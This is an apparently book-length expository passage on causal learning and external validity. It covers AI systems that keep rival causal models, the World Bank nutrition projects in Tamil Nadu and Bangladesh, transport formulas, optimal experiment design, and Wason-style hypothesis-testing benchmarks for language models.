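A learner that keeps its alternative models doesn't have to recover them later. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that keeps several complete causal models at once, each with its own arrows, equations and hidden variables. Before each experiment, the system records each model's prediction. It then compares the predictions with the result and describes in words what each model got wrong.

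EvoSCM tries patches first, adjusting numbers and equations before it changes arrows or hidden variables. But it checks each revised model against all experiments so far and discards any model that fails. This check would have stopped the forgetful learner in the Neurath's ship example from adopting A-and-C.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a wrong model at first fitted the data better than the right one. EvoSCM had to work out how the genes in a simulated cell influenced one another. After four observations, a model in which gene B activated gene C had an error of 0.061, while a second model, in which B suppressed C, had an error of 0.104. EvoSCM adopted the first model but kept the second, and ran experiments for which their predictions differed. In two of these, the measured responses were 1.61 and 115.25. The first model had predicted 6.69 and 24.56, and the second 0.60 and 78.25.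 After 16 observations, EvoSCM switched to the second model, which was correct.

EvoSCM, using the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, found every arrow and its effect in 77% of attempts across 45 such gene networks, compared with 18.5% for a standard agent and 34.1% for the best other method. In simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics, it raised the score for explaining the laws from 51.6% to 75.1% with GPT-5.5, and from 63.6% to 79.1% with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

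The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These scores are for the physics worlds with GPT-5.5.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% |
| Rewrites models freely instead of making targeted edits | 70.7% |
| Does not check revised models against past evidence or for consistency | 67.1% |
| Sees the result before committing to a prediction | 63.5% |
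| Keeps one causal model instead of six | 63.3% |
| Describes hypotheses in ordinary text instead of causal models | 48.2% |
| Chooses experiments at random | 47.5% |

Keeping several models made a difference of about 12 points, while making targeted edits instead of free rewrites made a difference of about 4. So having alternatives seems to have mattered more than how the system edited them. Four models did about as well as six or eight.

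Patching worked in one of the physics worlds. EvoSCM started with a force that weakened in proportion to distance, then added a factor that made the force fade faster at long range, and later corrected it at very short range. Each change fixed a different group of failed predictions, and together they led to the true law. A learner has little reason to go back while its patched model keeps explaining new results and still explains the old ones.

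All of these tests were simulations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real experiments are noisier and more expensive, and that nobody can look up the right answer afterwards.

### What going back costs

Noise can make a learner abandon a correct model. Suppose a machine gives the wrong response one time in 20. A learner that rejects its model after any failed prediction has a 64% chance of rejecting the right one within 20 tests. If it repeats each surprising test and goes back only if the repeat also fails, the chance falls to about 5%. This requires some extra tests and makes the learner slower to respond when the model is wrong. Each needless reversal also adds a retraction, and the efficiency argument for simple models depends on keeping retractions to a minimum.

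The best response can change from one result to the next. Suppose A and B have always lit this machine together, and before each test there is a 1% chance that the rule changes and the pair stops working. If the machine stays dark once, the probability of a misfire is 84%, so the learner should keep its model. If it stays dark again, the probability that the rule has changed is about 79%. The learner should consider both explanations, because it will keep patching if it considers only misfires and will abandon its model too soon if it considers only rule changes.

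Reversals can still be useful on balance. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tracked how a small language model's preferred answer changed as it worked through 260 multiple-choice questions. On a question about what starfish are, for example, its preferred answer changed from "fish" to "echinoderm". The model reversed itself in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher when it did. But only 52% of the reversals ended at the right answer. The questions also weren't about learning causes, and this comparison can't show that reversing caused the higher accuracy.

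Going back also requires old evidence. A learner that has kept only its current model can't check whether an alternative explains what it saw earlier. Tracking every combination of assumptions soon becomes impractical, since 20 true-or-false assumptions give more than a million combinations. EvoSCM limits the work by keeping only a few models.

Old evidence can mislead a learner too. In the hardest version of Alderete and colleagues' task, the machine needed C, D and E after the rule changed. A learner that required one fixed rule for all its results would reject this rule, because the machine had earlier lit with only A and B. Forgetting the old results would solve this problem, but would also bring back the mistakes that are possible with Neurath's ship. It is better to keep the results with their dates and allow models in which the rule changes, such as "A and B at first, then C, D and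 E", which fits the whole record.

This only works if the learner can represent the right alternative. Duhem pointed out that disproving one of two theories of light doesn't prove the other, because light might be something nobody has thought of yet. In the gene example, both models were on a list of possibilities that the system received at the start.

Enlarging the hypothesis space can also add a new model that fits the data but is wrong. Suppose a machine lights with A and B only when the room is warm, and the heating goes off partway through the tests. None of Alderete and colleagues' monitors covers temperature, but one checks for rules that have stopped working. An agent that acts on that monitor's output may conclude that A and B have permanently lost their effect. This conclusion fits every result until the heating comes back on.

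## When is a causal model justified in a setting where it has not been tested?

A causal model is justified in an untested setting when there is good evidence that the relations it relies on also hold there, or that researchers can measure and adjust for any differences. Success in the original setting is not enough, because the relations may depend on conditions that the new setting lacks. Researchers therefore distinguish a finding's internal validity, which is whether it is correct for the setting they studied, from its external validity, which is whether it holds elsewhere.

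### A nutrition program in two places

In 1980, a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began sending community workers to weigh children, give extra food to the malnourished and teach mothers how to feed their children better. A later evaluation found that malnutrition fell at an unprecedented rate in the project areas, mostly because of the project. The World Bank then used it as the model for a $67 million project in Bangladesh.

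The Bangladesh project aimed to cut severe malnutrition among children under two by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%. More than 90% of children in the project areas were weighed at least sometimes. But according to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), moderate malnutrition ended up only 1.2 percentage points lower than in similar areas without the project, and severe malnutrition only 0.2 points lower.

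The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses this case to show that causes depend on local conditions. According to *Making your policy work for you*, she explains that men in Bangladesh obtain the household's food, and that in many extended families mothers-in-law control how it is shared. Teaching mothers may therefore do little to change what children eat.

The World Bank's evaluators also thought the project had neglected other family members. Its planning document mentioned mothers 35 times, but husbands and mothers-in-law only once each. However, they blamed the disappointing results mainly on poor implementation, especially the training of community workers, and on mothers' lack of time and money. So the two places differed both in how well the program was run and in how families worked, and we can't tell from the results alone how much each difference mattered.

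Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, recommends breaking a policy down into the steps by which it is supposed to work and identifying the local conditions each step depends on. The table lists these steps and conditions for Bangladesh.

| Step | What it assumes | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Workers identify malnourished children | Workers can read growth charts | None of ten workers they tested recognized a chart showing adequate growth |
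| Mothers learn about nutrition | Advice reaches them | Mothers in project areas knew more, but over a third of those whose children received extra food had never discussed nutrition with a worker or at a meeting |
| Mothers act on what they know | They have the time, money and authority | 94% knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53% did so |
| Extra food improves diets | People eat it on top of their usual meals | 32% of women shared their extra food, and many others ate no more than usual |

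### What a causal claim leaves out

The claim "better advice improves children's nutrition" doesn't mention any of these assumptions. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that a general causal claim should have the form "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the conditions under which α causes β.

They illustrate this with an imaginary experiment. A court in Riverside County, California, sends postcards to people it has summoned for jury service. Half, chosen at random, get an ordinary reminder, and the others get a warning about fines or imprisonment. The warning raises turnout by 10%, so the researchers conclude that such warnings make jurors turn up. They then repeat the experiment in Orange County, which is richer, and the warning has no effect.

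The claim that warnings increase turnout could be wrong in four ways:

- The cause could be something else about the postcard, such as its longer text.
- The difference in turnout could be due to chance or a flaw in the experiment.
- The measured outcome might not be turnout, for example if the court counted people it had excused as having turned up.
- The effect might occur only under certain conditions.

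Random assignment mainly protects against the second problem. Esterling and colleagues conclude that even a perfect experiment can't establish a general causal claim without assumptions about the other three, and these assumptions have to come from theory and knowledge of the setting. The researchers in the story infer that wealth weakens the warning's effect. But Orange County differs from Riverside in many other ways, so they need separate evidence for this explanation.

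### Adjusting for a different population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can adjust for known differences between two populations. They complain that researchers usually list threats to a finding instead of stating what would justify applying it elsewhere, preferring to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

In their main example, researchers have tested a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, then

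P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. P refers to the city where the trial took place and P* to the new city. The formula, called a transport formula, multiplies the trial result for each age group by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the products.

Suppose 80% of younger patients (z = 1) and 20% of older patients (z = 0) recover with the treatment. If 90% of patients are younger, the overall recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If only 20% are younger, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

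To find out how much the treatment helps, we also need the recovery rates without it. Suppose these are 30% for younger patients and 20% for older ones.

| | First city, 90% younger | Second city, 20% younger |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery if everyone gets the treatment | 74% | 32% |
| Recovery if nobody does | 29% | 22% |
| Effect of the treatment | 45 points | 10 points |

Someone who simply applied the first city's result to the second would expect more than four times the true benefit.

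The formula is justified only for some differences between the two populations. To check whether it applies, Pearl and Bareinboim draw the causal model that both populations share and add a marker, S, with an arrow to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two places or whose background distribution might differ. The formula gives the right answer if z is a measured characteristic that the treatment doesn't affect, and if S is independent of y once we know z and have set x by intervention. In the example, this independence means that once we know a patient's age and have given them the treatment, knowing which city they live in doesn't help us predict whether they will recover.

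The two cities can still differ in who normally seeks treatment. This doesn't matter because the trial assigned treatment at random.

### When adjustment gives the wrong answer

The formula fails if the treatment works differently in the new city. Suppose the disease there is partly resistant, so only 40% of younger patients recover with the treatment. The overall recovery rate is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, but the formula still gives 0.32, which overstates the treatment's benefit as 10 percentage points when it is really 2.

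Better data on people's ages would not reveal this mistake. If resistance lowered the recovery rate to 10% in both age groups, no set of weights could give the right answer, because any weighted average of 80% and 20% is at least 20%.

Researchers could instead compare treated and untreated patients in the new city. This works if they have measured everything that influences both treatment and recovery, but then they no longer need the trial from the first city. If something unmeasured also influences both, the trial and the observations together can't determine the effect without further assumptions.

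Adjusting for the wrong variable can also be worse than not adjusting. Suppose two towns have equal numbers of younger and older patients, and the treatment works as in the original example, so the true recovery rate with treatment is 50% in both. The researchers didn't record age, but they know who uses a certain phone app, which has no effect on health or treatment. In the first town, 90% of younger patients and 10% of older ones use the app, so the recovery rate with treatment is 74% among users and 26% among everyone else. In the second town, half the younger patients and none of the older ones use it, so users make up 25% of patients. The formula therefore gives 0.74 × 0.25 + 0.26 × 0.75 = 0.38 for the second town, whereas the first town's unadjusted rate of 0.5 would have been correct.

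If the second town had fewer app users because it had fewer young people, some adjustment would have been necessary. Pearl and Bareinboim show with a similar example that researchers can't distinguish these two situations using only data on treatment, outcome and the substitute variable. To choose the right formula, researchers have to know why the populations differ.

A different formula applies when z lies between the treatment and the outcome, for example when z is whether a mother follows the advice she receives. The weights must then be the shares of mothers in the new population who would and wouldn't follow the advice if they received it. Tamil Nadu's figures could not supply these weights for Bangladesh.

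### The extrapolator's circle

This need for information about the new setting creates a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Scientists test substances on rats because they can't ethically test them on people. To know that rats are a good guide, they need to know that the substance works the same way in people. But if they could establish that directly, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

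Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms only where they are likely to differ. Scientists first work out the steps by which the substance causes harm in rats. They then look for evidence in people at the steps where the two species might differ, or at later steps, where the effects of an earlier difference should also show up. They can therefore learn from the rats without tracing the whole mechanism in people.

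Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, replies that this still requires a lot of knowledge. Biologists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand how, and social mechanisms are even harder to work out. Steel acknowledges that this limits the method in social science.

Checking one step in a mechanism, even a late one, can miss a second pathway that cancels the benefit, unless the check comes after the two pathways meet. In the Bangladesh project, many pregnant women ate the extra food, but some of them ate less of their usual food, so their total diet didn't improve. Checking only whether women ate the extra food would have missed this.

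### Can a prediction about a new setting be certain?

In *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?* (2022), Marcellesi argues that philosophers already know when predictions about a new setting are justified. He distinguishes these predictions from attempts to explain what has already happened there. Some of the predictions are deductive, meaning their conclusions must be true if their premises are. He concludes that an account of such predictions doesn't have to break Steel's circle.

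A prediction from the transport formula can be deductive, meaning that the only uncertainty is about its premises. If the treatment works equally well in both cities at each age, and 20% of patients in the new city are younger, then 32% of patients there must recover with the treatment.

But people usually disagree about the premises. In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) points out that transport formulas show which inferences are valid without showing that their assumptions are true. These assumptions can be demanding. To predict the size of an effect, researchers may have to assume that the causal relations have the same mathematical form and strength in both settings, and background theory rarely shows whether they do.

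Khosrowi also develops Steel's circle into a test of whether the evidence from the first setting contributes to the conclusion. Researchers need enough information about the new setting to support their assumptions, but not so much that it answers the question by itself. In the example of the two cities, a count of patients by age is easy to obtain, and it passes this test because it can't predict anyone's recovery without the trial. But the count doesn't support the assumption that the treatment works equally well in both cities, so researchers would need other evidence for that, such as laboratory tests for resistance.

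Even a prediction about the same place involves a new setting, because time has passed. Munger argues in *Knowledge Decays* that, for this reason, the conditions for carrying findings over to a new context can't strictly hold, but he accepts that most questions in social science have more serious sources of error. How much the passage of time matters depends on the subject. A trial of a treatment for broken bones will probably stay relevant longer than a trial of a social media advertisement.

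### Starting with the new setting

Reiss thinks that dividing the problem into internal and external validity encourages bad reasoning because it suggests that researchers must first establish a causal claim in an experiment and then ask where else it holds. He recommends starting with a hypothesis about the setting of interest and asking what evidence would support it. An experiment done elsewhere may be part of that evidence, but it has no special priority.

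He also criticizes the rule that a finding applies elsewhere unless there are compelling reasons to think otherwise. The rule works for parachutes, because their effect is so large that differences between people hardly matter. But if a substance is toxic to one species, we often have no compelling reason to think another species is different, because we don't know enough about it. Following the rule would then lead to many mistakes. If any reason for doubt were instead enough to block the inference, the rule would be useless, because two settings always differ.

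Reiss's approach would have changed the planning in Bangladesh. In 1985, a World Bank study concluded that malnutrition there was mainly a problem of poverty and rural employment. British officials later said planners needed to understand malnutrition there better before designing a large project. A planner who started with Bangladesh would have had to deal with this evidence before asking what had worked in Tamil Nadu.

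However, this approach doesn't remove the problem of external validity. When nobody has tried a policy in a place, much of the evidence about its effects there has to come from elsewhere, and someone still has to judge whether that evidence is relevant. Reiss's advice helps by changing the order of the questions, which makes planners less likely to treat a successful experiment as the default.

### Local facts as the justification

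The philosopher John Norton gives a more general reason for paying attention to local facts. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he defends his material theory of induction, which holds that facts about a subject, not universal rules of reasoning, justify inferences from evidence. For example, someone who has measured the melting point of one sample of pure copper can predict the melting point of others, because all samples of a pure metal melt at the same temperature under the same pressure. The same inference from one candle to others is poorly supported, because candles may be made of different mixtures of wax.

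On this view, the prediction about Bangladesh needs support from a fact that connects Bangladesh with Tamil Nadu. The claim that mothers decide what their children eat in both places would help, but it seems to have been false for many families.

Norton's examples from science also show that justification can be limited to a domain. Newton's mechanics still works for nearly every practical purpose. It fails for objects that move near the speed of light or are as small as atoms, which are far from the cases that originally supported it. But scientists can't always tell in advance where a theory's domain ends. Newton's theory didn't quite predict Mercury's orbit, even though much of the evidence for the theory came from the same solar system.

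The facts that justify an inference also need evidence. Norton allows scientists to adopt these facts as hypotheses at first, as long as they later find good support for them. The World Bank began preparing to expand its project into a national program before it had that support. The results of the midterm study were not yet available, and the Bank relied partly on the project's own monitoring data, which looked good. Later comparisons with areas outside the project showed that these data had exaggerated the benefits.

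Norton is more optimistic than many philosophers about underdetermination. He argues that if two theories make different factual claims about the world, some possible observation can decide between them, and that any advantage one theory gains tends to grow as it supports further inferences. But he is talking about mature sciences with a wide range of evidence, and he accepts that fragmentary evidence may not favor a single theory. Someone deciding whether to copy a program from another country usually has fragmentary evidence.

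### What success in many settings would prove

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent, or decision-maker, does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of changes in its circumstances, it must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data.

An agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. The changes are interventions that alter a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or swapping yes and no. Changes can also be mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random with known probabilities. The theorem applies only if the agent has low regret under every such mixture, including those that affect variables it can't observe.

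The survey of walking and sleep shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent guesses whether a randomly chosen person sleeps well, and gets one point if it is right. With probability r, somebody makes the person take a daily walk. Otherwise, a noisy neighbor makes the person sleep badly. The agent knows r but not which of these happened.

If walking affects sleep, 80% of people who have to walk will sleep well, so the probability of good sleep is 0.8r. The best agent therefore switches its guess from "badly" to "well" when r rises above 0.625, because 0.8r is then above 0.5. If walking has no effect, the probability is 0.5r, and the best agent never has a reason to switch. An observer who finds the value of r at which the agent switches can therefore work out what its choices imply about the effect of walking: 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

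The proof uses switching points like this to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's score. It works in all but a few finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the score but not its average.

If the agent isn't perfect, the reconstruction is less exact. In this example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.04 could switch anywhere between r = 60% and r = 65%. The observer would then estimate that the probability of good sleep after a forced walk is between 77% and 83%. Richens and Everitt proved that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though the reconstructed model may leave out weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make decisions with low regret under these changes.

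Success in a few settings doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose someone tests the agent only at r = 20% and r = 90%, and it gives the best guess both times. It might switch guesses anywhere between those values, which would fit any probability of good sleep after a forced walk from about 56% to 100%. It might also have memorized the two answers and have no causal model. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law didn't meet the conditions either, because the many new solar systems it was tested on were all of the same general kind.

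The theorem does imply that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under at least one of these changes. But it doesn't identify the change or show that the agent is likely to encounter it. It also has some important restrictions:

- It covers decisions that don't affect the environment, such as making a prediction, but not actions such as driving a car.
- It doesn't cover changes that introduce new variables or alter which cases the agent gets to see.
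- An observer can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show what form the knowledge takes inside the agent.

The theorem doesn't show how an agent can acquire a causal model, either. Observations often don't determine the direction of an arrow in the model, so an agent trained only on observations would need further assumptions or interventions to handle every change.

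### Do people prefer causes that work everywhere?

People take some account of whether a causal relation depends on background conditions. In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) asked 182 adults to imagine being scientists on another planet. In one scenario, they investigated whether eating plants called yonas gave lizard-like animals called zelmos sore antennas.

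Participants first saw an experiment in which yonas raised the share of zelmos with sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. They then saw a second in which half the zelmos had drunk salty water and half fresh water. The average effect was again about 40 points, but the results for the two groups depended on the condition.

| Increase in sore antennas after eating yonas | Salty and fresh water groups | Average |
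|---|---|---|
| Stable relation | 36 and 38 points | 37 points |
| Unstable relation | 83 points with salty water, 1 point with fresh water | 42 points |

Participants were more willing to agree that yonas cause sore antennas when the relation was stable, even though it was no stronger on average. A third experiment suggested that people may also see stable causes as better guides to action.

The transport formula shows why this preference makes sense. Suppose only 10% of zelmos in another region drink salty water and nothing else relevant differs. Yonas will then raise the share with sore antennas there by about 37 points if the relation is stable, but by only about 9 points if it is unstable.

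However, the experiment made the background condition easy to notice. Participants saw separate tables for the two kinds of water and a note on whether the results were similar or different. The results therefore show that people can use information about stability, but not that they would look for it on their own. Even a relation that holds with both kinds of water might depend on something else that nobody varied.

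### Recording where a causal belief applies

A learner can also store the conditions under which it found each causal relation. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an AI agent that records these conditions along with the relation's time scale, the evidence for and against it, and any open questions. Before using the relation in a new task, the agent checks whether the recorded conditions match the current ones. Truth maintenance systems keep similar records to trace mistakes, but this agent also uses its records to help decide whether to use a relation.

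CauProphet gives each piece of evidence a weight, w, based on the agent's confidence in it. It starts with a prior score for the relation, adds the weights of the supporting evidence and subtracts those of the contrary evidence. If the total is L, the probability that the relation holds is

1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

CauProphet keeps findings from different conditions or time scales separate. Suppose five findings support a relation when prices are rising and five contradict it when prices are falling. If each has a weight of 1 and the prior score is 0, combining them gives a total of 0 and a probability of 50%. Keeping them separate gives 99% for rising prices and 1% for falling prices, so the combined estimate would be a poor one in either market.

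In one test, the agent CauProphet started with the hypothesis that shares with unusually low trading volume tend to have higher returns the next day. Later results showed that the hypothesis worked better in some periods than in others, so the agent added this variation to its explanation and used the revised version to choose its next test. Across two studies of this kind, CauProphet's rankings of shares matched their actual returns 25.4% better than those of an agent that kept its notes as ordinary text. On 24 questions about real events, its forecasts were 28.6% accurate, compared with 21.3% for a simpler agent.

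These tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from storing conditions. The agent could also have predicted share prices better without finding true causes. The formula treats the findings as independent, so findings that share a flaw could make the agent too confident.

An agent like this can also record only the conditions it notices. A cook who has only ever boiled eggs at sea level has no reason to write down the air pressure, so the cook would not find it when checking the record in the mountains.

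## Which new evidence would tell rival causal models apart?

New evidence distinguishes rival causal models when they predict different results. A learner can estimate in advance how much a test will reveal, which often saves a great deal of effort. But the estimate covers only the models the learner has thought of, so even a well-chosen test can fail to rule out a false model.

### How much a test is likely to reveal

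Researchers measure uncertainty in bits. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Two tests of the machine with three objects left four hypotheses: only A, only B, A-or-B, and A-and-B. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, the same as for two tosses of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

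| Next test | Hypotheses that predict light | Hypotheses that predict dark | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together again | all four | none | 0 bits |
| A alone | only A, A-or-B | only B, A-and-B | 1 bit |
| A alone, then B alone | (depends on the first result) | (depends on the first result) | 2 bits |

Whatever the machine does with A alone, two hypotheses remain. B alone then decides between them, so these two tests always identify the rule.

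No other first test would have done better than testing A and B together. Of the original 11 hypotheses, seven predicted light and four predicted dark, which gives an expected gain of 0.95 bits. Repeating the test is now worthless only because all the surviving hypotheses predict the same result.

Good tests split the possibilities roughly in half. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, point out that testing every pair of 100 compounds takes 4,950 experiments. If exactly one pair works, and it still works in a larger mixture, a chemist could start by mixing 71 of the compounds, which contain about half of all the pairs. Each such test gains about one bit of information, and identifying one of 4,950 equally likely pairs takes only 12.3 bits.

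Noise lowers the information gained from a test. If the three-object machine gives the wrong response one time in ten, testing A alone yields about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

The expected gain also depends on what the learner already believes. The experienced learner who had seen six AND machines was 87.5% sure of A-and-B after A alone failed, so testing B alone has an expected gain of 0.54 bits for that learner, compared with 1 bit for the undecided novice. For someone 99% sure, it would be 0.08 bits. A learner who is confident and wrong will therefore expect to learn little from the test that would correct the mistake, much like the players in learning traps.

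Bramley and colleagues cite studies in which adults and children chose tests that were more informative than random ones, but were much less efficient than an ideal learner. Choosing the best test at each step does not always produce the best series of tests, although planning further ahead made little difference in problems like theirs.

### How many experiments it takes to find the arrows

No amount of observation could separate the three causal models of the slightly unreliable gas grill. The knob might affect the gas and the gas the flame, the flame might affect the gas and the gas the knob, or the gas might affect both the knob and the flame. Setting the gas level by hand tells all three apart. Only the flame responds in the first model, only the knob in the second, and both in the third. Turning the knob is less useful because nothing else responds in either the second or the third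 model, so it can't separate those two.

*Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) uses three models of this shape and shows that the best experiment depends on which models are being compared. If the only question is whether X causes Y or the two are unconnected, intervening on Y is useless because X would not change under either model.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to identify any causal model of N variables when the researcher knows nothing about the arrows in advance. In each experiment, the researcher randomizes some variables, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and observes the rest. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough. If each can randomize any number of variables independently,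 log₂ N + 1, rounded down, are enough. In the worst case, fewer would not be enough in either situation.

| Variables randomized per experiment | Experiments that are enough for 48 variables |
|---|---|
| One | 47 |
| Up to four | 23 |
| Any number | 6 |

Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. If an experiment randomizes X but not Y, and the two remain associated no matter which other variables are held constant, X directly affects Y. If they don't, either Y affects X or there is no direct link, and a second experiment is needed to find out which. That experiment can randomize Y but not X, or neither. Randomizing both gives no information about the link between them.

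With seven variables, three experiments are enough to randomize one member of every pair without the other. Each variable gets a different three-digit code made of 0s and 1s, excluding 111. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, and the experiment for that digit randomizes only one of the two variables. An eighth variable would need the code 111. All three experiments would then randomize it, so a fourth round of observation without randomization would be needed.

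Observations made beforehand can further reduce the number of experiments needed. The chain of 50 variables had 50 equivalent versions. Randomizing every second variable determines the direction of every arrow in one experiment, because each link then has exactly one randomized end. A researcher who can randomize only one variable at a time can start in the middle, see which neighbor responds, and find the source of the chain in at most five experiments. Eberhardt conjectured a general formula for such cases, based on the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another. According to *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024), later researchers established the minimum number of experiments.

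These results depend on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the researcher sees. They also assume that each experiment reveals the true independences, which in practice takes a large sample. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) considers systems with hidden causes or feedback.

Models with the same arrows can still differ, since arrows from A and B to C fit both a rule where C requires A and B and a rule where either is enough. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model to choose experiments for systems with known arrows. The model put 99.8% of its interventions on the causes of variables that had more than one cause. In a system of five variables, its median prediction error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method based on expected information gain with the same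 number of experiments.

### When a test that should succeed is worth running

People often test a hypothesis by trying cases they expect to fit it. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1960) showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one followed it. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told yes. Every other triple that fit this guess would also get a yes, because the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

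*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of 29 people stated the rule correctly at their first attempt and 21 eventually got it right. For every ten triples that fitted their current idea, the six tried about 18 that didn't, while people whose first answer was wrong tried only two or three.

Psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for a hypothesis instead of trying to disprove it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of it is better described as a positive test strategy, in which people check the cases where they expect a yes. These checks can also expose a mistake, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, as the three-object machine can illustrate.

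| Learner's hypothesis | Truth | Relation | Test that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-and-B | A-or-B | too narrow | one that should stay dark, such as A alone |
| A-or-B | A-and-B | too broad | one that should light, such as A alone |
| Only A | Only B | partial overlap | either kind, such as A alone or B alone |

In the first row, every combination that the learner expects to light the machine does light it, so positive tests can never reveal the error. Wason's task has the same structure, because people who see 2, 4, 6 are led to guess rules narrower than the true one.

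In other situations, positive testing is the better strategy. Suppose one of 200 foods gives someone a rash, and they think there is a 50% chance that it is strawberries. Eating strawberries has an expected information gain of 1 bit. Eating one of the other 199 foods has an expected gain of about 0.03 bits, because it will probably be harmless whether or not strawberries cause the rash.

### Do language models look for evidence against their hypotheses?

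*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapted Wason's task for language models. A model might be given three vertebrates when the hidden rule was "animals". It then had up to 20 turns to propose new sets of three things and guess the rule. Each of 12 models played 100 games.

| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68% |
| GLM-5 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41% |
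| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 12% |

Models that relied less on positive tests tended to win more games, with a correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models that don't reason at length before answering. Klayman and Ha's analysis would predict this pattern, because Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games so that the obvious first guess was too narrow. The result doesn't show that negative tests are better in general.

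The rules GPT-5.2-Chat proposed were also a problem, along with the choice of tests. In 92% of the games it lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, when the correct rule was about what the words meant. Testing that idea more severely would only have shown that the model needed to look for a better one.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested language models on number rules like Wason's, using two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to pick a property of the model's last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second was to find two rules at once, one for triples that belong and one for those that don't. The table shows how often six models that reason before answering found the rule.

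| Model | No extra instruction | Think in opposites | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% |

On average, the instructions raised these models' success rate from 42% to 56%. For five models that answered without reasoning first, the success rate rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second.

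Running more negative tests is only one way to find more rules. When the researchers switched on reasoning in the three Qwen3 models, all three found more rules, even though a smaller share of their tests went against their own hypotheses.

The benefit partly carried over to finding causes. On similar machines with four or eight objects instead of three, the instruction to think in opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%, but QwQ-32B's only from 80% to 82%. The researchers also trained Qwen3 models to imitate the answers these models had given to the number task under this instruction. The trained models then did better on the machine without the instruction, though not as well as with it.

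### Choosing the test and seeing what happens

In the study by Samiei and colleagues, the adults who chose their own tests solved 67% of the AND machines. The study had 306 adults in all and included two other groups. People in one group each watched the tests and results of someone who was choosing. People in the other proposed their own tests but saw the results of another person's tests. These are the results for AND machines, with 51 people in each group.

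| Group | Identified the active objects | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

The first two groups had the same evidence, so an ideal learner would have done equally well in either. Samiei and colleagues think choosing helps because people can test the hypotheses they have in mind. A watcher may be wondering about object 2 while the other person is testing object 4, and may not notice what the result rules out.

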